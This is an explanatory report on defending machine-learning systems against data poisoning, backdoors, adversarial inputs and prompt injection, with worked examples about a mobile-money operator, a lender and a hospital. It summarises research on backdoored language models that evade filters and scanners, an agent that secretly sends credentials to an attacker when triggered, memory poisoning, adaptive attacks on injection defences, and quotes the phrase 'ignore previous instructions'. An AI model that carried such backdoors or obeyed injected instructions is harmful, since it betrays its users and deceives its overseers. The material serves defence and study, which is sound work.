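In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published ten steps for securing AI data. The first, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, is to verify that sources use trusted, reliable and accurate data. This can exclude anonymous contributors and abandoned web domains, but it leaves a smaller and less varied dataset. Some organisations also have little choice of sources. The mobile-money operator, for example, has to learn from its customers' transfers, including those of dishonest customers. A trusted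 source can also pass on poisoned data that it collected from someone else.

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has changed it. AESIA recommends keeping every data source under version control, so that the organisation can trace each change to the person who made it. The operator could store each label with the investigator's name, the time and the previous value. If it later learns that an investigator took bribes, it can find every label that person set.

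Records like these can deter insiders and make repair possible, but they do not prevent poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, a technique that traces an attack on a working model back to the responsible training examples. This is much more useful if the organisation knows who supplied those examples. Recording the origin of each batch takes little effort, while recording it for each example takes more storage and discipline. Neither record helps if the supplier lies about the origin.

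### Hashing and signing datasets

A dataset's publisher can release a hash, a fingerprint of the file, alongside the data so that users can check that their download matches. This stops an attacker from swapping the data between the publisher and the user, for example by buying an expired domain that hosted it.

A matching hash proves that the data are unchanged since someone computed the hash, but not that they were clean at that point. If an attacker adds 250 poisoned documents to a collection on Monday and the publisher hashes it on Tuesday, anyone who downloads the collection on Wednesday will get the poisoned documents, and the hash will still match.

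A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file, because only the holder of a private key can produce it. But the holder may have approved a poisoned file in good faith. It is therefore best to hash and sign a dataset straight after somebody has checked it, and again at each handover. The organisation should keep the hash where the account that writes the data cannot change it, or an attacker using that account could replace both the data and the hash.

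Hashing takes very little computation. The main difficulty is data that changes for legitimate reasons. A web page that its owner has corrected fails the check just as a hijacked page does, so a dataset made of links gradually shrinks.

### Restricting who may write or label

Access limits stop unauthorized people and programs from changing the training data, but the mobile-money operator also needs its second approver to guard against dishonest investigators. AESIA describes a similar insider risk in one of its examples, where an employee alters the labels in a biometric attendance system so that it mistakes one person for another.

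Suppose the operator's investigators clear 2,000 disputed transfers a month as genuine. If a second investigator takes three minutes to check each one, the checks take 100 hours a month. The operator can skip this check for decisions that confirm fraud, since a fraudster gains mainly from false clearances. It still has to accept the risk that two investigators might collude.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

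Checking a random sample is cheaper than approving every label. If 400 of the operator's 2,000 clearances are false, the chance that a random sample of 20 contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − 400/2,000)²⁰ = 1 − 0.8²⁰ = 98.8%, or about 99%

That takes one hour instead of 100. The operator should do it before retraining, and whoever set the labels should not be the one who checks them.

The same method works badly on a large text collection. Studies of language models have found that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough for a simple backdoor. If there are 250 among 10 million, the chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains at least one is:

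1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%

The reviewer must then recognise the document as poisoned. The next table shows the effect of recognising only half of the poisoned documents, at one minute of review per document.

| Documents read | Hours | Chance that the sample contains poison | Chance that the reviewer finds any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 167 | 22% | 12% |
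| 60,000 | 1,000 | 78% | 53% |
| 120,000 | 2,000 | 95% | 78% |

Reading 120,000 documents would take one person about a year, but a clean sample of 10,000 is weak evidence about the whole collection, and an auditor should not accept it as proof. Spot checks are most useful where an attacker would have to poison a large share of a small pool, such as one investigator's decisions, or where the organisation can limit the checks to new or little-known contributors.

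### Filtering outliers

Software can examine all 10 million documents. Most filters rely on poisoned examples looking different from the rest. AESIA suggests using statistical tests to flag unusual values and comparing each label with those of the most similar examples. It also lists RONI (reject on negative impact), which rejects data that make the model less accurate. RONI requires extensive retraining when examples are tested one at a time, and it is little help against a targeted attack that leaves overall accuracy intact.

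Vassilev and colleagues report that filtering works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data. Two well-known filters failed against attacks that used correctly labeled poisoned examples to plant backdoors in malware classifiers.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the same weakness in filters for language-model data. It tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on data from many contributors. Most configurations found no poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, on a scale where 1 means a filter catches all the poison and flags nothing else. The poisoned examples were ordinary-looking questions and answers on the right subject, so little distinguished them from clean data.

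In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave the defenders much more help. They told one language model to favour a subject such as the United Kingdom and to answer general questions concisely. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns or that a judge model rated even slightly favourable to the subject. The remaining answers looked harmless, but many of the models trained on them still picked up the preference.

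The researchers tested 11 defences on the data, in some cases telling the defender how the attack worked and which subject it favoured. None of the word-frequency and judge filters flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same as the false-alarm rate on clean data. When asked for a favourite, GPT-4.1 named the UK 56% of the time after training on data filtered by the fully informed judge, and 44% after training on data in which another model had paraphrased every answer. The figure was 50% when a random tenth of the data was removed instead, and near zero for models trained on clean data.

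Filters still help against some attacks. The same word-frequency and judge filters caught every example of a standard backdoor that used an odd trigger word. The *Phantom Transfer* datasets were entirely poisoned unless the researchers deliberately diluted them, and the attack's strength depended on the percentage of poison. An outsider who controls 250 documents among millions probably could not use this attack, but a supplier who generates a whole fine-tuning dataset could. The experiment therefore matters most to organisations that buy synthetic data.

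Filtering also discards good data. *TraceGuard* (2026) warns that a filter may remove more legitimate examples from some sources than from others, and that removal does not prove a contributor meant harm. If most of the operator's customers live in cities, a filter might treat ordinary rural transfers as outliers. The model would then be retrained on fewer rural transfers and might block more rural customers' payments. The operator should count the flagged records by region before deleting any.

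### Robust training

Robust training limits the influence of poisoned data that other defences miss. One method, trimmed loss, leaves out the examples that the model fits worst. Another splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote.

Suppose the operator trains 101 models on separate parts of its data, and 70 of them classify a transfer as fraud. Each example an attacker inserts goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. The attacker would have to change 20 votes to get a majority for "genuine", so inserting 19 or fewer examples cannot alter the result. Few defences in the field can offer such a proof. But it covers only that one decision, and an investigator who corrupts 400 labels could reach all 101 models.

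The operator would also have to train 101 models, each on about 1% of the data, and these models would probably be less accurate. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect a model, similarly reduces accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues report that most defences against backdoors are designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers, and that researchers have proved an impossibility result for defending against attacks on a whole subgroup of cases.

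AESIA recommends bagging, which trains several models on random samples, as well as boosting and a trimmed-loss method. Boosting needs particular care because many versions give extra weight to examples that the model gets wrong, and some of those may be poisoned.

Adding clean data is simpler, but the evidence that it works is mixed. It weakened the *Phantom Transfer* attack, whereas Souly and colleagues found that it hardly affected a backdoor that needed only a fixed number of examples. An organisation cannot rely on this defence unless it knows which attack it faces.

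### Loading a model from a public repository

The files of a downloaded base model can be dangerous before the model produces any output. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can put malware in model files that runs when the model is loaded.

Much of this risk comes from the file format. Many older models use pickle, a Python format that can carry instructions as well as data. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the numbers and a description of their layout. The organisation should prefer safetensors, review any extra code from the repository before running it, and open unfamiliar files on an isolated machine. It should also record each model's exact version and hash, since a publisher can replace a model under the same name.

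These steps cost little and stop conventional malware, but they do not affect a backdoor in the weights, because a safe format stores poisoned values unchanged.

### Scanning for backdoors

Microsoft built a scanner that checks a language model's behaviour for signs of a backdoor. Backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the data used to poison them, sometimes including the trigger. They also focus on the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and often respond to a partial version of it. The scanner extracts memorised text, tests suspicious fragments and ranks the likely triggers.

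*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a good result, but the sample of clean models is small. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 models.

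The scanner works less well on triggers that produce varied outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a backdoored model would leak its trigger, an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise, in freely generated text. Only one of 512 samples was related to it. This suggests that leaks are rare when the trigger is a style rather than a phrase, although the test did not use Microsoft's full procedure, which prompts the model with special formatting tokens.

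Other scanners from autumn 2026 have different weaknesses:

| Scanner | What it examines | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Weights of small language models, without running them | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Failed when the attacker trained the model to evade the scan |
| *TokenScanner* (2026) | Add-on files for image generators | Detected 96.55% of backdoors | Flagged 10.95% of clean files |
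| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) | Eight language models | Identified all three backdoored models | Marked all five clean models as suspicious |

The effect of *TokenScanner*'s 11% false-alarm rate depends on how rare backdoors are. If 10 of 1,000 files have one, it would flag about 10 bad files and 108 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. An organisation needs a quick second check, or it will soon start to ignore the alarms.

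Khilar's method also needs the original base model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it for comparison. The attacker who defeated it did so without making the backdoor less reliable or changing normal accuracy. Scale may also be a problem. Khilar quotes TrojAI, a US government research programme, as concluding that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. A clean scan therefore justifies somewhat more confidence in a model but does not prove that the model has no backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) stresses the need for redundant defences.

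Asking a model about itself is also unreliable. In the *Phantom Transfer* study, direct questions raised suspicion in every evaluation of the ordinary poisoned models, but they also did so in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. They worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger. If a model can act through other software, testers should record its actions as well as its answers. *SilentCall* (2026) demonstrated an agent that sent credentials to an attacker when the trigger was present, while giving the user the same reply as it did without the trigger.

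### Retraining an acquired model

Many organisations fine-tune their base models anyway, and Souly and colleagues think continued training on clean data may eventually remove some backdoors. But attackers have designed backdoors to survive fine-tuning, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove them. Specialised removal methods did better in tests, even when the defender did not know the trigger.

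A defender who does not know the trigger cannot easily tell whether retraining has worked, because a model that behaves well afterwards may have behaved just as well before. Retraining also takes computing time and can make the model perform worse. For high-stakes uses, replacing a suspect model may be cheaper than trying to clean it. The online lender uses its base model only to process job titles and employers' names, so a list of occupations might replace it.

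### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI SBOM, to be used alongside an ordinary one. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated the minimum elements for ordinary SBOMs in July.

The AI list has seven clusters, according to the news site SecurityWeek: metadata, models, performance indicators, infrastructure, security properties, system-level properties and dataset properties. If researchers discover poison in a public dataset, a buyer with complete lists can find the affected products in minutes. The list does not reveal undiscovered poison, and its accuracy depends on the supplier.

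The document is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis expects in *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that it may become a reference point in procurement and supplier contracts. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that the document will probably change as AI develops. A contract should therefore name the edition it relies on.

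### Supplier clauses

Security terms in a contract can help an organisation meet the supplier requirements of both NIS 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, but "The supplier shall follow good security practice" would be hard to enforce. It is better to ask for something the buyer can check:

| Subject | What the supplier agrees to do | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | List the datasets, base models and subcontractors behind each version | An AI bill of materials with every delivery |
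| Integrity | Sign datasets and model files | The signature, using a key received separately |
| Labels | Have a second person approve changes | A sample of the change log |
| Updates | Give 30 days' notice and keep the previous version available | Version numbers and release dates |
| Testing | Allow the buyer to scan and test the model | The buyer's own results |
| Tampering | Report suspected poisoning within 24 hours and name the affected versions | A yearly exercise with a fictional case |
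| Subcontractors | Pass the same terms on | Copies of the relevant clauses |

The hospital that pays a company in Nairobi to label X-rays would care most about the clauses on labels, integrity and subcontractors, while a customer renting a language model would care more about those on updates and reports of tampering. The clauses help with NIS 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 only if somebody checks the evidence, and a supervisor or auditor may well ask to see the record of the last check.

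The publisher of a free model will not sign these terms, so the organisation acquiring it has to do the work itself: pin the version, check the files, scan the model and record what remains unknown.

### When the supplier discloses no training data

Many suppliers refuse to say what training data they used. They may want to protect trade secrets or personal data, or to avoid copyright claims. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* points out that a customer who outsources training never learns which data the trainer used. A dishonest trainer only has to deliver a model accurate enough to pass the customer's test.

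The buyer's options all have drawbacks. Refusing to buy may rule out the most capable models. The buyer can scan an open-weight model, but such a model often comes with no contract and no better account of its training data. A model rented through an API comes with a contract, but the buyer cannot scan its weights. A hospital may therefore have to choose between a supplier it can hold responsible and a model it can inspect.

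The supplier's secrecy mainly limits the hospital's ability to react. When a dataset is reported to have contained poison, the hospital cannot tell whether its model is affected. Full disclosure would be less help in finding unreported poison. If the supplier handed over 10 million documents, the hospital's chances of finding poison by spot check would be those in the spot-check table, and the filters might find nothing.

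As a reasonable compromise, the supplier could keep its data confidential but promise to answer specific questions, such as "Did you train on this dataset?", within two working days. An independent assessor could also inspect the supplier's controls and report to buyers without revealing the data. The first arrangement depends on the supplier's honesty and the second on the assessor's skill, but both give the buyer more than a general assurance would.

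The remaining option is to limit the damage a backdoor could do. Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing applications to treat models as untrusted components. A diagnostic model that only sets the order in which a radiologist reads all the X-rays can do less harm than one that decides which X-rays nobody reads. If the hospital needs the second kind of model, it has a much stronger reason to reject a supplier that will not answer questions.

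### Poisoned retrieval sources

A language model that looks up documents can give a poisoned answer even if its weights are clean. For example, a hospital assistant might retrieve a forged dosing guideline and repeat it to a doctor.

The same measures apply to the documents the assistant searches, but some work better here. The hospital can limit the collection to approved sources, let only two named editors add documents, and hash each guideline after a pharmacist has approved it. Showing the source next to the answer gives the doctor a chance to notice something odd. Removing a false document takes effect at the next search, whereas removing it from a trained model may require retraining. However, somebody has to keep the collection up to date, and the assistant cannot answer from pages that nobody has approved.

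Agents that store notes for later sessions need the same care. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that a malicious document can plant a false entry in an agent's memory, so deleting the document may not be enough. Defences that reword how the material is presented to the model gave inconsistent results across models and were fragile against attackers who adapted to them.

Provenance records alone may not reveal the attack either. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that tracked whether an agent recalled a memory before sending an email. It raised false alarms in 41.2% of 4,160 harmless sessions across 13 models. An unpoisoned agent also recalls a deadline and then emails the team, and the detector ignored the recipient's address, which was the only difference. A list of permitted recipients would be a simpler safeguard.

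### Feedback used for retraining

The best-known real cases of poisoning involve models that learned from their users. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and took it down in less than 24 hours, after users had taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted altered samples from a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, so that it would misclassify the family. Vassilev and colleagues note that all these attacks relied on the model continuing to update after release.

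An organisation can make poisoning through feedback harder by delaying the use of feedback in training and limiting how much any one source can contribute. The mobile-money operator could hold complaints until an investigator has confirmed them, and cap the number of training examples from any one account or group of linked accounts. The delay means the model learns about new kinds of fraud later. The cap does little against an attacker with thousands of unconnected accounts.

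The retrained model should also pass a test on examples that the public cannot influence. The online lender releases a new model every Sunday if accuracy holds. If it compares each model with the previous week's and tolerates a fall of half a percentage point, an attacker could lower accuracy by 0.4 points a week without any model failing the test. After 12 weeks, the model would be almost five points worse. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline would reveal the decline in the second week, when it reached 0.8 points.

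The lender should report results separately for each known type of fraud, since a targeted attack may leave the overall figure unchanged. It also has to add newly confirmed cases to the test from time to time, or the test will gradually stop resembling the applications the lender receives. Whoever chooses those cases can influence which models pass, so adding one should need a second person's approval too.

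## Protecting deployed models from adversarial inputs

A model trained on clean data can still be easy to evade. Unlike a poisoner, an evasion attacker only has to find an altered input that the finished model gets wrong.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

In the usual notation, the attacker's problem is:

- Choose δ to maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y is the right answer, θ is the model's parameters and L is the model's error. δ is the set of changes, one for each feature of the input, and ε is the most that any feature may change. Without this limit, the attacker could swap a photo of a stop sign for a photo of something else.

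Suppose a fraud model multiplies each of 100 features by a weight, adds up the results and flags an application if the total exceeds a threshold. Every weight has a size of 0.05, but some are positive and some negative. The attacker lowers each feature that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises each of the others by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, but together they lower it by:

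100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5

An application that scored 0.4 above the threshold now scores 0.1 below it, although no single change is conspicuous. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.05, so a test with random noise would not reveal the weakness. With 10,000 features, changes of 0.001 each would be enough to push the score below the threshold.

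Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs because they behave almost linearly. Their attack calculates how the error responds to each input value, then shifts every value by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error. It made a simple classifier misread 99.9% of handwritten digits, though people could still read them.

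That calculation requires access to the model's parameters. An attacker without access can estimate which way to change the input by querying the model, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attacker can also prepare the attack on a substitute model, since an input that fools one model often fools others.

### Adversarial training

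Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the training process:

- Choose θ to minimise the average, over the training examples, of the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) that any permitted δ can cause

In adversarial training, the developer alters training examples to fool the current model, labels them correctly, updates the model's parameters on them and repeats. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of this method on a digit classifier, its error rate under their attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

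The method does not guarantee robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer can only approximate the worst permitted change, so a better attack may find a worse change than any used in training.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on three standard benchmarks. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each one by up to the number of steps shown.

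| Benchmark | Permitted change | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 steps | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 steps | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 steps | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The robust models are between 6 and 21 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images, partly because their designs differ. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

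The newest model in that comparison dates from 2024. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6% on CIFAR-10 under attack without adversarial training, but its model is randomised and must be tested differently, so the result does not clearly beat 75.3%. More computing power is unlikely to close the gap soon. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching about 90% with current methods would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as one of the best existing models needed.

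Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an organisation is choosing between the two CIFAR-10 models, and the ordinary one fails on every attacked input. If all errors were equally harmful, the robust model would be the better choice only if more than about 7% of inputs were attacks. If a successful attack did as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, the threshold would fall to about 0.08%. A developer of photo-sorting software probably shouldn't accept the lower accuracy, but the operator of a border checkpoint might.

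Robustness also depends on the type of attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the researchers counted only each model's worst result, robustness fell below random guessing.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee against sufficiently small changes to an input. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the answers.

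Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state the theorem, which is due to Cohen and colleagues. If the most common answer has probability p₁ under the noise and the runner-up has probability p₂, no change smaller than the following distance can alter the result:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The defender has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

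R measures the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attack on the fraud model shifted 100 features by 0.1 each, a distance of √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, so a guarantee of 0.64 would not have covered it. On a typical ImageNet picture with about 150,000 colour values, a distance of 0.64 allows the attacker to change every value by less than half a step. The guarantees therefore cover much smaller changes than the tests in the table, and the percentages are not comparable.

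On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues classified 79% of unaltered images correctly and could guarantee a correct answer for 74% at a distance of 0.5 and 64% at a distance of 1. Adding more noise extends the guarantee but makes the model less accurate. Their best result at a distance of 2 was 40%, with a model that classified 68% of unaltered images correctly. They tested only 100 images, so each figure could be off by several points.

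The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses 2,000 model runs per image as its standard. At that rate, the mobile-money operator would need 4 billion runs a month for its 2 million transfers. The paper's alternative method needs only 51 runs per input but offers a weaker guarantee. On average, attackers can change the answer undetected on at most 5% of future inputs, but the method guarantees nothing about any particular input or group of customers, and a patient fraudster might look for those where the check fails.

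Smoothing can work on data other than images. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that a smoothed network intrusion detector resisted attacks better than guaranteed. However, the researchers prepared those attacks on a different model, which makes this a fairly weak test.

Such a guarantee means only that the answer is stable. If the model wrongly classifies a fraudulent transfer as genuine, smoothing can guarantee that it will still do so after small changes to the input. Software errors can also invalidate a guarantee. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed program for Lipschitz-bounded networks, another type of certified model, that reported 98.42% of test images as robust, although an attack could change the answer on many of them. These networks limit how fast their outputs can change as the input changes. They need only one run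 per input, but the developer has to build and train them specially.

### Input checks, query limits and ensembles

Most organisations will start with cheaper measures, such as input checks that reject an input, or send it for review, before anyone acts on the model's answer. The online lender could reject impossible dates and compare the stated employer with payroll records. It's much harder to recognise an adversarial input from its statistical properties alone. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers got past ten such detectors, and that detecting these inputs is as difficult as building a model that resists them.

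Real attackers are often less sophisticated than researchers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 uncertain cases, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. Sending uncertain inputs to human reviewers is therefore sensible if there are enough reviewers, but it does not help when the model misclassifies an input with high confidence.

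Query limits slow an attacker who has to experiment. If the mobile-money operator suspends an account after five blocked transfers in a day, an attacker who needs 1,000 blocked attempts would take 200 days with one account but two days with 100. The operator should therefore count attempts across linked accounts and devices. It should also hide the model's scores, because an attacker who sees only "blocked" or "accepted" learns less from each query.

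A query limit has to be based on normal use. Few honest customers apply for a loan more than three times a month, and a cap of 1,000 queries would not have stopped the fraudster who needed only 40 applications. Query limits do not stop attacks prepared on a substitute model.

An ensemble, which combines the answers of several models, gives limited protection because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues found that averaging models did not significantly reduce their vulnerability. Combining a robust model with an ordinary one can recover some accuracy. One such hybrid was 4.3 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, the smallest loss among the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared at the 8-step limit. An organisation will probably gain more by combining different kinds of evidence, such as a fraud score and a rule about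 the age of the account.

### When the attacker has to keep the input valid

Most of the published figures are for images, where an attacker with access to the file can change every pixel slightly and still have a valid picture. Physical attacks are harder because stickers on a road sign, for example, have to work at different distances, angles and light levels. But the attacker doesn't need to keep the change small. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, some of which used masks or deepfakes. A second source of evidence, such as a map of speed limits or a depth sensor, can help because the attacker would have to fool that too.

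An attack on a fraud or malware model has to alter the input without stopping it from working. A malicious program must still run, and a fraudulent transfer must still reach the fraudster's account. Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks designed for images often produce impossible inputs when applied to network traffic or phishing pages, although newer methods account for these constraints.

This gives the defender an advantage. If the attacker in the linear example could change only 10 of the 100 features, shifts of 0.1 would move the score by just 0.05. To move it by 0.5, the attacker would have to shift each of the ten by 1.0. The lender can therefore make evasion harder by giving more weight to facts that are difficult to fake, such as two years of salary payments, than to a job title typed into a form.

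Second, an attacker's changes do not have to be small. Nobody compares a fraudulent application with an honest original, so the fraudster can replace "student" with "dentist". A malware author can add thousands of lines of code that never run. A guarantee against small changes is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist these attacks. The lender would do better to list what a fraudster can change and how much money or effort each change takes, generate applications within those limits and use them for adversarial training. The published accuracy losses for image models do not show how much accuracy the lender's model would lose, so the lender would have to measure that itself.

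### Why language models confuse instructions with data

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Developers solved it with parameterised queries, which define the command before adding the user's text, so the database treats that text only as data.

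Language models do not separate instructions from data, according to David C in the UK National Cyber Security Centre blog post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. A developer can label a CV as "data", but the label is just more text. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advises against using a language model where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

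### What adaptive attackers did to the filters

Many defences try to recognise malicious text, mark outside material as data or train the model to ignore instructions in that material. They can look very effective against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get round a model's restrictions. They adapted their attacks to each defence and put considerable resources into improving them. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most of the 12 had found attack success rates near zero.

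Filters are still useful despite this result, because many real attackers have less skill, time and money. But an organisation should not treat a supplier's figure from a fixed list of attacks as the probability that an attack will fail. Attackers can also improve their chances by trying repeatedly, for example by sending an assistant a hundred emails. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since superseded. Attacks on the model in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

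Blocking particular phrases is an especially weak defense. A filter can catch "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can word the same request in many other ways.

### Limiting what the model may do

A firmer approach is to assume that the model will sometimes do what the attacker wants and to restrict the actions it can take. Ordinary software checks each action against fixed rules, which a persuasive email cannot change. David C recommends that when a model reads material from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person would have. A hospital assistant reading a stranger's email could then draft a reply but not open patient records or send anything.

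CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, applies this idea in more detail. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works:

1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan.
2. A second model reads the untrusted material but cannot use any tools.
3. A conventional program carries out the plan, keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before every action.

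If a user asks the assistant to send a report to a colleague, a hidden instruction in the report cannot add a step to the plan. If the instruction changes the recipient's address, the program can detect that the address came from an untrusted document and block the email.

With these restrictions, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used almost three times as many tokens, according to Narisetty and colleagues. CaMeL also requires developers to rebuild the agent. Another system, Progent, checks each action against a list of permissions and can work with an existing agent. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks in the same test from 39.9% to 1.0%.

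Narisetty and colleagues warn that these figures also come mostly from fixed lists of attacks, the same kind of evidence that made the 12 defences look strong. In June 2026 they published their own test of Progent on a small open model. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the researchers used one weak model and one handwritten attack, and have not tried a stronger automated attack. The case for limiting actions still rests more on how the systems work than on extensive testing.

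Some gaps would remain even if the rules worked perfectly. A user may paste in an attacker's text, which the system then treats as trusted. The rules may permit a harmful action, such as emailing confidential data to an approved address. Limits on actions also do not stop a poisoned document from making the assistant give a doctor the wrong dose in an ordinary answer. To guard against this, the hospital still needs approved sources and a doctor who checks them.

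### What a framework auditor would recognise

Auditors from conventional security will know some of these measures under other names. Adversarial training, randomised smoothing and ensembles do not appear by name in the ten measures of NIS 2, the 72 subcategories of the AI RMF or the 93 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001.

| Measure | Closest requirement | What the auditor may overlook |
|---|---|---|
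| Limits on a model's actions | ISO/IEC 27001 control 8.3, information access restriction; NIS 2 (i), access control | The assistant may have its own account, with more access than the person whose email it reads |
| Input checks | Control 8.28, secure coding; NIS 2 (e), secure development | An input in the right format can still mislead the model |
| Query limits | Control 8.6, capacity management; control 8.16, monitoring | A limit that prevents overload may be far too high to stop probing |
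| Separate planning and reading models | Control 8.27, secure system architecture | Both models may have access to the same tools |
| Adversarial training, smoothing and ensembles | None by name; control 8.29, security testing, and AI RMF Measure 2.7 can cover their results | The method may protect only against changes that real attackers don't make |

If the lender adds adversarial training to its Statement of Applicability as its own control, it might record which changes to an application it trained the model to resist, how many altered applications still get through, how much accuracy the model lost on honest applications, and who accepted that loss. An auditor can ask for these four facts without understanding the mathematics.

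## Testing the defences and judging the remaining risk

An auditor can check the lender's records on adversarial training, but the records do not prove that their figures are right. An organisation has to attack its own model to find out how much risk remains, and it has to know how far it can trust the result.

### What counts as evidence

Organisations that follow the AI RMF judge their own evidence. Under NIST's Measure function, they document their test sets, metrics and tools, test the system in conditions similar to real use, and involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not its front-line developers. They also record any risk they will not or cannot measure. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the Playbook, suggests tracking "time-to-bypass", how long an attacker needs to get past a defence. It also suggests comparing claimed and actual performance through red teaming,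 in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission.

Under ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation has to evaluate how well its security works and carry out internal audits at planned intervals. Internal auditors must be impartial, so a data scientist should not audit their own model. In the two-stage certification audit, outside auditors first review the documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether the organisation follows them. They return for shorter audits every year and a full one every three years. They check conformity with the standard and the organisation's own rules, but do not normally test models by attacking them.

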